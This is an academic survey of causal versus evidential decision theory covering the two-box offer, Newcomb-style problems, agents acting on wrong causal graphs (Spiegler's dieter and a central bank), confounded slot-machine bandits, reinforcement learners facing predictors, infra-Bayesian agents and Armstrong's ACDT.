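A subtler version of the objection is that the buyer seems unable to form a stable belief about the boxes. As he leans towards box 1, he gets evidence that the seller foresaw this and left box 1 empty. So he leans towards box 2, and then gets the same kind of evidence about that box. Suppose no money were at stake, and someone just asked him to name the box that the seller did *not* expect him to name. He would have the same difficulty, although no decision theory would be involved. So it may seem unfair to blame CDT for what he does with a belief he couldn't form properly.

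But the two-box offer works even if all his beliefs are true. He knows that buying a box doesn't change its contents, and that the seller is right 75% of the time, so any box he buys will probably be empty. On Monday, he can predict his average loss on Tuesday to the cent. CDT doesn't use this information, because it evaluates each box by his credence that it is full, not by his credence that it is full *if he buys it*.

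He doesn't need an unstable belief either. Suppose that after wavering, he is 50% confident that each box is full. Each box then looks worth $0.50 more than its price, so he buys one. This would be a good decision if his choice were as unpredictable as a coin toss, because the seller would then be right only half the time. But he knows that she is right more often than that.

Completing the causal graph doesn't help either. The buyer could add a variable for whatever the seller read in him, with arrows to his choice and to her prediction. But when he evaluates do(buy box 1), he cuts the arrow into his choice, so the contents of the boxes don't change. The same thing happened when the graph for two identical programs included their shared source code.

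It is hard to blame his model for the loss, because a false model would have saved him money. If he believed that his purchase caused the prediction, he would calculate a 25% chance of finding money in whichever box he bought, so he would follow CDT and buy neither.

The examples differ in how far a false belief is responsible:

| Case | False belief | Would correcting it change CDT's advice? |
|---|---|---|
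| Someone blames a lesion when smoking causes cancer | No arrow from smoking to cancer | Yes, to abstaining |
| Muggsy thinks smoking protects people | An arrow from smoking to cancer | Yes, to abstaining |
| Armstrong's player thinks the predictor is guessing | The predictor's accuracy | Not if she considers each round by itself |
| The two-box offer | None | There is nothing to correct |
| Newcomb's original problem | None | There is nothing to correct |

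The objection succeeds in the smoking and Muggsy cases, but only partly in Armstrong's game, because a player who learns the predictor's true accuracy still values a single round at +1 or more.

Ignoring a true correlation is not always a fault, though. Neal describes a voter who is tolerant, which inclines people towards the liberal candidate she supports, and conscientious, which inclines them towards the conservative. She takes her decision to vote as evidence that other conscientious people will vote, but not as evidence about anyone else. Most conscientious people support the conservative, so EDT recommends that she stay at home, even if voting is almost no trouble. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. CDT probably also recommends staying at home if she is purely selfish, but because one vote hardly ever changes the result.

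After voting, she would have some bad news about other voters but no reason to wish she had stayed at home, apart from the small trouble of voting. A two-boxer who finds only $1,000 is in a similar position, since taking one box would have left her with nothing. The buyer, in contrast, regrets his purchase by CDT's own standards as soon as he makes it, so the offer is a stronger argument against CDT than Newcomb's problem is. He would also regret declining by those standards, since both boxes would then probably be full, but declining costs him nothing.

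### Separating the theory from the model

Sjölander's causal graph has separate variables for the decision theory a person follows (D) and her subjective model of the world (M). A theory's score is its average result in the test from the smoking example, where a policymaker makes everyone follow that theory.

CDT scores at least as well as EDT if the models are correct and a theory affects welfare only through acts. If the followers of a theory all have the correct figures for the population, they all choose the same act, so imposing the theory has the same result as imposing that act. CDT recommends the act that would give the highest average welfare if everyone performed it, so no theory that leads everyone to the same act can do better.

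Sjölander also proves that a new theory, "personal decision theory", scores at least as well as any other. Under this theory, each person chooses what would be best for her individually. If smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, everyone smokes under CDT as he defines it, but only the 60% smoke under personal decision theory. The assumption of correct models is very demanding here, because each person must know exactly how she would fare under each act. The advantage over CDT also depends on his definition of CDT, which uses population averages. Someone who follows CDT with her own credences can already account for what she knows about herself.

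In Newcomb's problem, the theory can affect people's welfare without going through their acts. A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education will make the same predictions whatever theory a policymaker imposes. But following a theory might also change someone's eye movements, body language or brain activity, and a predictor who uses these will respond to the change. Let Δ be how much more likely a prediction of two-boxing is if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. CDT's followers get the extra $1,000, but more of them find an empty box. With the usual payoffs, and a predictor whose record is good enough for EDT to recommend one box, the difference between the scores is

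CDT − EDT = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

CDT scores higher than EDT if Δ is below 0.1 percentage points, and lower if Δ is above that. For example, if imposing CDT made a two-boxing prediction 2 percentage points more likely, EDT would score $19,000 more.

The policymaker can't infer Δ from the predictor's good record. The predictor could be right 99% of the time by using education alone, if education strongly influenced which theory people followed. EDT would still recommend taking one box because of the correlation. But imposing EDT on people would leave their education unchanged, so the predictions would stay the same and everyone would lose $1,000. Eells and Spohn disagreed about much the same question of whether the predictor responds to the decision itself or to something earlier.

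Some theories that randomise can score higher than both. Suppose the predictor predicts two-boxing with probability *p*² when someone takes both boxes with probability *p*. The best *p* is then 0.05%, which scores 25 cents more than always taking one box.

### What if the followers' models are wrong?

CDT's guarantee requires correct causal models. Suppose a policymaker thinks it equally likely that a lesion explains the link between smoking and cancer and that smoking causes cancer. She expects a fraction *w* of CDT's followers to choose the wrong graph in either case. EDT's followers know the population rates and always abstain. With the earlier figures, CDT scores 10 × (1 − *w*) more than EDT if the lesion is responsible, and 14.1 × *w* less if smoking is. Imposing CDT is better on average if *w* is below about 42%. If cancer has a utility of −1,000 instead of −100, *w* must be below about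 4%. Her choice of theory then depends mainly on how well she thinks people can identify causes.

EDT's followers could also have the wrong figures, for instance from a biased sample. If a theory affects people only through their acts, its score depends on which acts its followers choose. CDT's followers can therefore be badly wrong about the risk of cancer without lowering CDT's score, as long as they choose the same act they would have chosen with the right figures.

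A wrong estimate of the predictor's accuracy doesn't hurt CDT's followers in Newcomb's problem. They take both boxes whatever they think about the prediction, unless they believe their choice causes it. If CDT scores lower than EDT there, correcting that estimate wouldn't close the gap. In Sjölander's terms, the difference comes from D, not M.

Sjölander's assumption about correct models also limits what the score can show about EDT. EDT's followers must use the correlation that exists in the actual population, where many people choose in other ways. If everyone in the smoking example followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smokers' cancer rate could not be estimated. Sjölander sees a "touch of circularity" here, but answers that the model exists before the act and helps to produce it. This explains how the followers can choose, but not why they should adopt the old population's figures as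 their own credences. A defender of EDT who thinks that self-knowledge changes those credences can argue that the score tests only the naive version of the theory.

### Does scoring the theories beg the question?

In the smoking example, the evidentialist can object that the score isn't neutral, because imposing a theory there amounts to intervening on people's acts.

In Newcomb's problem, the causal decision theorist can object that the score gives EDT credit for making a full box more likely, when a person standing in front of the boxes can no longer influence the prediction. The referee in *On Functional Decision Theory* holds that taking both boxes is rational there, even though one-boxers usually end up richer. A causal decision theorist can still accept Sjölander's result. If she were the policymaker and could impose a theory before the predictor studied anyone, then according to CDT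 she should impose EDT whenever Δ was above 0.1 percentage points. She can agree that this is the best policy and deny that it determines what a person at the boxes should do.

The difference between a policy and a single choice is clearer in Neal's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two embezzlers can each either let the other receive $1,000,000 or take $1,000. If a policymaker made everyone cooperate, each person would get $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 if she made everyone defect. But if a mixed population forms pairs at random, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors. Sjölander's framework so far covers only people who act independently of one another, so it doesn't assign scores in this case.

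Comparing payoffs in a single problem can't settle the matter, because for any theory, someone could invent a problem that rewards people just for following a rival. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this point, and it is why their example involves a voluntary loss. The seller responds only to the acts she expects, rather than rewarding anyone for following EDT, and anyone can decline without paying anything.

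A causal decision theorist might still say that people who decline could have done better. They usually leave two full boxes behind, and would have made $2 by buying either one. Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, which Neal discusses, shows why this complaint doesn't favour CDT. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the chooser must bet on whether the prediction was right. Her total winnings are:

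| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

After an agent has chosen her boxes, CDT treats that choice as evidence about the prediction, so it recommends betting that the predictor was right if the predictor is more than 75% accurate. But whichever boxes she took, and whatever the prediction was, the opposite choice followed by the opposite bet would have paid exactly $50 more. So a person who follows CDT could have done better too. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking one box and betting that the predictor was right pays $105 on average. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong pays $50 more for any given prediction, but loses $5 on average.

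Neal thinks that nobody could set up the insurance problem without simulating people's thoughts, and that with such simulations CDT recommends the sensible choice. He points out that knowing about the later bet will change how some people choose, so a predictor that relies on past choices needs records of people who also expected to bet. A similar doubt might apply to the two-box offer, because a buyer who knows how the seller makes her money has a good reason to be unpredictable, though people find this difficult even when they try. In rock-paper-scissors, where being predictable is also a disadvantage, Oesterheld and Conitzer report that an online program had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost.

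## Can experience correct a wrong causal model?

Someone who acts on a wrong causal graph will eventually see the results, but these may not reveal the mistake. Suppose Cheryl wrongly believes that bananas cause the potassium deficiency that gives her migraines, and she starts keeping a diary. If she goes on grabbing whatever is at hand each morning, her entries will fit her graph no matter how many she makes.

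Suppose she acts on her graph and gives up bananas. She expects migraines on 12% of days, the rate in her diary for days without a banana, but gets them on 26%. So a change of habit can expose the mistake, provided the deficiency doesn't influence whether she sticks to her diet. But she might blame the extra migraines on something else, and she no longer has banana days for comparison.

Everitt and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent's past acts are evidence about hidden facts in its environment, because those facts may have helped cause the acts. Its record of choices is therefore not a randomised trial. They also note that the do-operator has meaning only once someone has specified a graph, so the agent can't use CDT's formula to choose one.

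### Trials with and without a predictor

Tossing a coin to decide who smokes can show whether smoking causes the cancer, which the diary can't. Suppose 1,000 people from the smoking example each do this. The lesion doesn't affect the toss, so about 150 of the 500 smokers and 150 of the 500 abstainers will have it. If the lesion causes the cancer, each group should have 92 or 93 cases. If smoking causes it, there should be about 167 cases among the smokers and 47 among the abstainers. The trial can't distinguish the lesion from early disease, but CDT gives the same advice for both.

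An evidential decision maker can accept the result and still abstain from smoking. She has learned that smoking is not a sign of the lesion when a coin flip determines who smokes, but she has not learned what smoking would be a sign of if she made the decision herself.

Coins are less helpful when someone predicts how the chooser behaves. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the chooser's policy, her probability of taking one box, but not what she will do in a particular round. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If she takes one box 70% of the time, the opaque box has a 70% chance of being full in any round, whatever she does in that round.

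| Probability of one-boxing | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

A chooser who tosses a coin in every round will find that two-boxing pays 10 on average and one-boxing pays 5. These averages correctly estimate the effect of each act as long as she keeps tossing the coin. But if she therefore starts always choosing both boxes, the predictor will leave the opaque box empty and she will get 5 each round, whereas she would get 10 if she always took one box.

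Bell and colleagues expect similar problems with self-driving cars. A company could test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers wouldn't know which style a car was using that day, so they would treat it the same either way, and careful driving might do better because it prevented accidents. If the company then made all its cars careful, drivers would learn that the cars always yield and might start cutting them off. The trial would have measured only the effect of driving carefully on a given day, without a reputation for it.

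### The dieter's dilemma

People can also keep a wrong graph despite accurate data because of how they use the data. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler 2016) models a decision maker who never questions her graph but fits it to long-run frequencies, including the frequencies of past choices. The decision maker estimates the probability of each variable given its direct causes *in her graph*, then multiplies these probabilities together.

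Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, gives the example of a dieter who can take a supplement. It does nothing for her health, which is good half the time whatever she does. The level of a chemical in her blood is abnormal only when she is ill and hasn't taken the supplement. The true graph is

supplement → chemical ← health,

but she believes

supplement → chemical → health.

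She correctly believes that the supplement keeps the chemical normal, but wrongly believes that a normal level keeps her healthy. If good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs her *k*, she should never take it.

Let *p* be the proportion of the time that she takes it. Her data give her four correct figures:

- P(normal level | supplement) = 1
- P(normal level | no supplement) = 0.5
- P(healthy | abnormal level) = 0
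- P(healthy | normal level) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5p) = 1/(1 + p)

She then combines them along her chain and calculates that her probability of being healthy is 1/(1 + *p*) with the supplement and half that without it. The supplement therefore seems to be worth 1/(2(1 + *p*)).

This apparent benefit depends on how often she takes the supplement. If she almost never takes it, a normal level nearly always means she is healthy, and the supplement seems to be worth 0.5. If she always takes it, her level is normal even when she is ill, so a normal level is a weaker sign of health and the apparent benefit falls to 0.25.

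When the cost is between 0.25 and 0.5, neither habit can last, because the supplement looks worth taking if she never takes it but not if she always does. Her behaviour is stable only when the apparent benefit equals the cost, which happens at *p* = (1 − 2*k*)/(2*k*). Spiegler calls such a stable pattern a "personal equilibrium". The exact definition allows for occasional slips, so someone who always means to take the supplement still has some data about going without it.

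| Cost of the supplement | How often she takes it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Always | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | Two-thirds of the time | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | A quarter of the time | 0.1 |
| 0.5 or more | Never | 0 |

In the 2014 version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, Spiegler applies the same reasoning to a government that can choose austerity or expansion. Low growth combined with expansion causes high public debt, but the government thinks debt causes low growth. Growth doesn't depend on the government's policy, so it should expand and have the social programmes. If it values growth more than four times as much as the programmes, it always chooses austerity. If it values growth between two and four times as much, it can't settle on either policy.

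The dieter could find her mistake in a complete set of data. Her graph implies that, among people with a normal level, those who take the supplement are as healthy as those who don't. In fact, half of those who take it are healthy, compared with all of those who don't. Even a direct comparison of health with and without the supplement would show no benefit.

Experience can expose some wrong graphs but not others. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that two graphs can fit exactly the same distributions if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose causes have no arrow between them. The chemical is such a collider in the true graph but not in the dieter's. Cheryl's two graphs meet both conditions, so her diary didn't expose the mistake.

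Spiegler suggests two reasons why someone like the dieter might not notice that her causal model is wrong. First, she may look up only the correlations her graph calls for, and those don't reveal the error. Second, her data may have gaps. If some records cover only the supplement and the chemical, and others cover only the chemical and health, she never sees the supplement and health together. If she then fills each gap from the other records in the natural way, she ends up with exactly the beliefs of someone with the wrong graph.

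Slips can also affect whether a mistake survives in the smoking example. Suppose everyone thinks that smoking causes cancer and tries to abstain, though the lesion is the real cause. If the few who slip do so at random, 18.5% of them will get cancer, the same as everyone else. People will notice that smoking is harmless and take it up. But if people with the lesion are four times as likely to slip, 33.4% of those who slip will get cancer. The gap of about 15 percentage points is enough to keep everyone else abstaining, so the mistake survives.

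*On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler 2021) finds that reversing an arrow can harm everyday decision makers less than an outside observer would expect. The dieter's case suggests how. An observer who shared her graph but had data only from people who hardly ever took the supplement would recommend it at any cost below 0.5. At a cost of 0.4, someone who always followed this advice would lose 0.4, while the dieter loses only 0.1 because she cuts back in response to her own data. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler derives upper limits on such losses for people who adjust for the wrong variables.

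Her behaviour can also reveal her graph to others. Someone with the true graph would refuse the supplement whatever it cost, whereas the dieter takes it less and less often as the cost rises from 0.25 to 0.5. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2021) shows how an analyst can identify a person's causal model from how often she chooses each option.

### A central bank that leaves out expectations

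Another of Spiegler's examples, adapted from the economist Thomas Sargent, has both a missing variable and people who anticipate a policy. Suppose unemployment is 5% on average, and each point of *unexpected* inflation lowers it by a point. The public knows the central bank's inflation target and expects the bank to meet it. The bank wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. Expected inflation doesn't reduce unemployment, so the best target is zero.

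The bank's causal graph has no variable for what the public expects. While the bank aims for zero inflation, the actual rate still fluctuates by chance, and the bank sees that each extra point of inflation goes with one point less unemployment. It therefore raises its target to 2.5%, expecting unemployment to fall from 5% to 2.5%. But the public now expects 2.5% inflation, so average unemployment stays at 5%. If the bank keeps adjusting in this way, it ends up with 5% inflation and 5% unemployment.

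The random fluctuations were close to a randomised trial. They correctly showed what happens when inflation departs from the target, but the bank used them to predict the effect of changing the target.

### Using a hidden cause without identifying it

A learner can sometimes make good use of a common cause without knowing what it is. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines. Two facts together determine which machine a gambler is drawn to: whether he is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino knows this, though the gamblers don't, and its machines detect drunkenness and adjust their odds. The resulting chances of winning, averaged over the hidden facts, are:

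| | Plays machine 1 | Plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn to machine 1 | 15% | 45% |
| Drawn to machine 2 | 45% | 15% |

Gamblers who play the machine they are drawn to win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors pay gamblers to play a machine chosen at random. These gamblers win 30% of the time, so the casino passes. The two machines look equally good in both sets of data. Standard learning algorithms, which look for the machine with the higher average payout, did no better than choosing a machine at random.

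A gambler who treats his own inclination as evidence can win 45% of the time by noticing which machine he is about to play and then playing the other one. He doesn't need to know that drunkenness or blinking lights are involved. With both sets of data, he could work out the 45% before trying it. Half of all gamblers are drawn to each machine, so the 30% win rate from the random trial must be the average of the 15% from following the inclination and the unknown rate from going against it.

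Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and compared each algorithm's wins with those from always playing the better machine. A standard algorithm fell short by about 150 wins per 1,000 plays. When it also took the inclination into account, the shortfall was about 11. For a version that started with the gamblers' records, which gave the payout from following each inclination, it was about 1.

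In a second casino, machine 1 pays out more often in the gamblers' own records (40% against 15%), but machine 2 pays out more often in a random trial (37.5% against 35%). Gamblers again do best by going against their inclination, which wins 60% of the time for those drawn to machine 1 and 30% for those drawn to machine 2.

The inclination works much like the urge in the tickle defence, but here it improves the advice of causal decision theory (CDT). Someone who relied only on P(win | do(machine 1)) would ignore what he knows about his own inclination. He should use P(win | do(machine 1), drawn to machine 2), as a version of CDT that first conditions on all his evidence does.

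The method needs an inclination that the learner can notice before acting, and data on the results of going against it. It also helps only if the hidden cause affects which act is better by causal standards, and the smoking lesion doesn't. In the casino example, the machines don't respond to a gambler's strategy. If they could recognise people who went against their inclinations and lower their odds, the 45% might disappear as soon as anyone tried to exploit it.

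### Where learning can settle

Bell and colleagues study value-based reinforcement learners in an environment that does respond to the learner's policy. These learners keep an estimate of the reward from each act, update it with experience, and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which means that every act the learner takes is the best one *given that policy*.

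In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only policy a learner can settle on is always taking both boxes, because two-boxing pays 5 more whatever the prediction. A learner that settles will therefore get 5 per round, when it could have gotten 10 by always one-boxing. More exploration doesn't help, since occasional one-boxing hardly changes the policy that the predictor responds to. A learner that explores less might do better, because if it happens to start with one-boxing and never learns what two-boxing would pay, it may keep one-boxing.

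The result depends on what the predictor knows. If it forecasts every act, including exploratory ones, with fixed accuracy, one-boxing pays more on average, and an ordinary learner can discover this.

The result also depends on whether the learner evaluates single acts or whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies and end up with the policy EDT would recommend. In the table, such a learner would compare 10 with 5 and take one box. CDT also favours this policy if the learner adopts it before the predictor examines the learner.

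Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the traveller's policy, and surviving is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which averages 5. One common type of learner chooses its current favourite except when it explores, which it does rarely, so it can't follow that policy. If it chooses its favourite 95% of the time, Death will usually be there, and the learner will average only 0.95. It will then come to favour the other city, where the same thing will happen. Even if it spends half its time in each city over a long period, it won't average 5, because Death knows which city it favours at any given moment.

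Another common type, a "softmax" learner, chooses each act with a probability that rises with its estimated value, and over time it increasingly favors the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if this shift happened slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three acts in which even a softmax learner can't converge, because its estimates move it away from the only ratifiable policy.

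Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the learner's own policy may have the same effect if a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. In simulations the learners kept switching between moves, but Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that they would never settle.

### Preparing for the worst

*Infra-Bayesian* agents can deal with models that may be wrong by leaving some hypotheses without probabilities and choosing the policy whose worst result under those hypotheses is best. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

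Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and the predictor reads the agent's policy. The agent took one box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is optimal. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing pays $9 on average and two-boxing $2. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they note that the agent had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that an agent with the right model of how its policy affects the prediction will take one box, but not that an agent could get such a model from experience.

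In another experiment, with two levers, the agent did have to learn. One lever gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. "Safe" worlds have no other rewards or losses. In "risky" worlds, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the better-looking lever. (The reported losses imply a 1% chance of this per pull, and 100 pulls per run.) A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table gives results for the Bayesian agent that always chose the lever with the higher expected reward.

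| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median expected loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, starting at 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, starting at 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, starting at 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the bad starting probability could learn from experience which kind of world it is in, but usually only after a disaster, because each pull without one is almost as likely in a risky world as in a safe one. Once it knows which lever pays more often, it would avoid that lever if it thought the world was at least 4% likely to be risky.

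The infra-Bayesian agent avoids these losses, but in safe worlds its caution makes it pull the worse lever almost always. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses, which is the problem that motivates the approach, because both agents had considered risky worlds. Neither a worst-case rule nor averaging can guard against a causal graph that nobody has thought of.

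### Can CDT learn new arrows?

In *ACDT* (2020), Stuart Armstrong proposed a version of CDT in which the decision maker learns from her encounters with predictors. She first cuts the arrows into her decision, as usual. She then considers causal graphs with extra arrows *from* her decision to any other variable, including earlier ones. She uses experience to find which graph predicts best, and applies CDT to it.

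In Newcomb's problem, an agent who tries both choices a few times finds that a graph with an arrow from her choice to the prediction fits the results better. Suppose her initial credence in this graph is one in a million. The new graph implies that the predictor is right 99% of the time, while her ordinary graph implies 50%. With the usual payoffs, she should take one box once her credence in the new graph exceeds about 0.1%. Eleven correct predictions in a row would raise it above that threshold.

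But what she learns depends on how she varies her choices. If she tosses a coin that the predictor can't foresee, the predictor will be right only half the time, and she won't learn the arrow. If she chooses in her normal way, she will learn it, but Cheryl could learn a false arrow from bananas to her deficiency in the same way. Armstrong could reply that Cheryl would discover her mistake when she gave up bananas and still had migraines on 26% of days. A chooser who switches to one-boxing, however, keeps finding full boxes. So a deliberate change of habit may be a better way than a coin to find out what a policy will lead to.

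Armstrong expects this decision maker to eventually refuse to pay the sender of the termite letter. She may at first consider a causal arrow from paying to the termites, but with enough experience she will learn that it doesn't improve her predictions.

She will learn this only if she records the occasions when no letter came as well as those when one did. Out of 10,000 occasions on which the sender investigates her house, about 100 will involve termites. If her policy is to pay, she will receive about 9,900 letters, all when the house is free of termites. If her policy is to refuse, she will receive about 100 letters, all when it has them. The letters alone would therefore strongly support the false arrow. Comparing the two policies over all the occasions would show a termite rate of about 1% under both. ACDT also discusses allowing extra arrows only to variables that are already causes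 of her decision, which would exclude the arrow to the termites from the start.

Experience of this kind doesn't help someone who faces a problem only once. She might learn from other people's results, but only if she already thinks they are evidence about her own graph, and ACDT doesn't assume this. Armstrong suggests that she could start with a higher credence in the extra arrow when she has good evidence that an accurate predictor exists. She would then take one box, but mostly because of her prior credences. Correcting her model is even harder if she never sees the result, for example because the money goes to a charity that may not exist.

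ACDT leaves open what the extra arrows are. Armstrong argues that people learned about causation from experience, and would have a different idea of it if they met predictors all the time. But two-boxers can object, as they can to structural CDT, that forcing a different choice after the predictor had filled the opaque box would not change its contents.

In a repeated game, the chooser can avoid this problem by drawing the arrow from her policy to later predictions. Her policy exists before the predictor examines it, so this is ordinary causation. Someone who first hears about the boxes after the predictor has finished can't draw that arrow. If she draws one from her choice to the prediction anyway, it represents a correlation, and she will take one box for the same reason as an evidential decision maker. One reader of ACDT commented that it would be easier to convince him of a non-causal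 decision theory than of a different causal structure.
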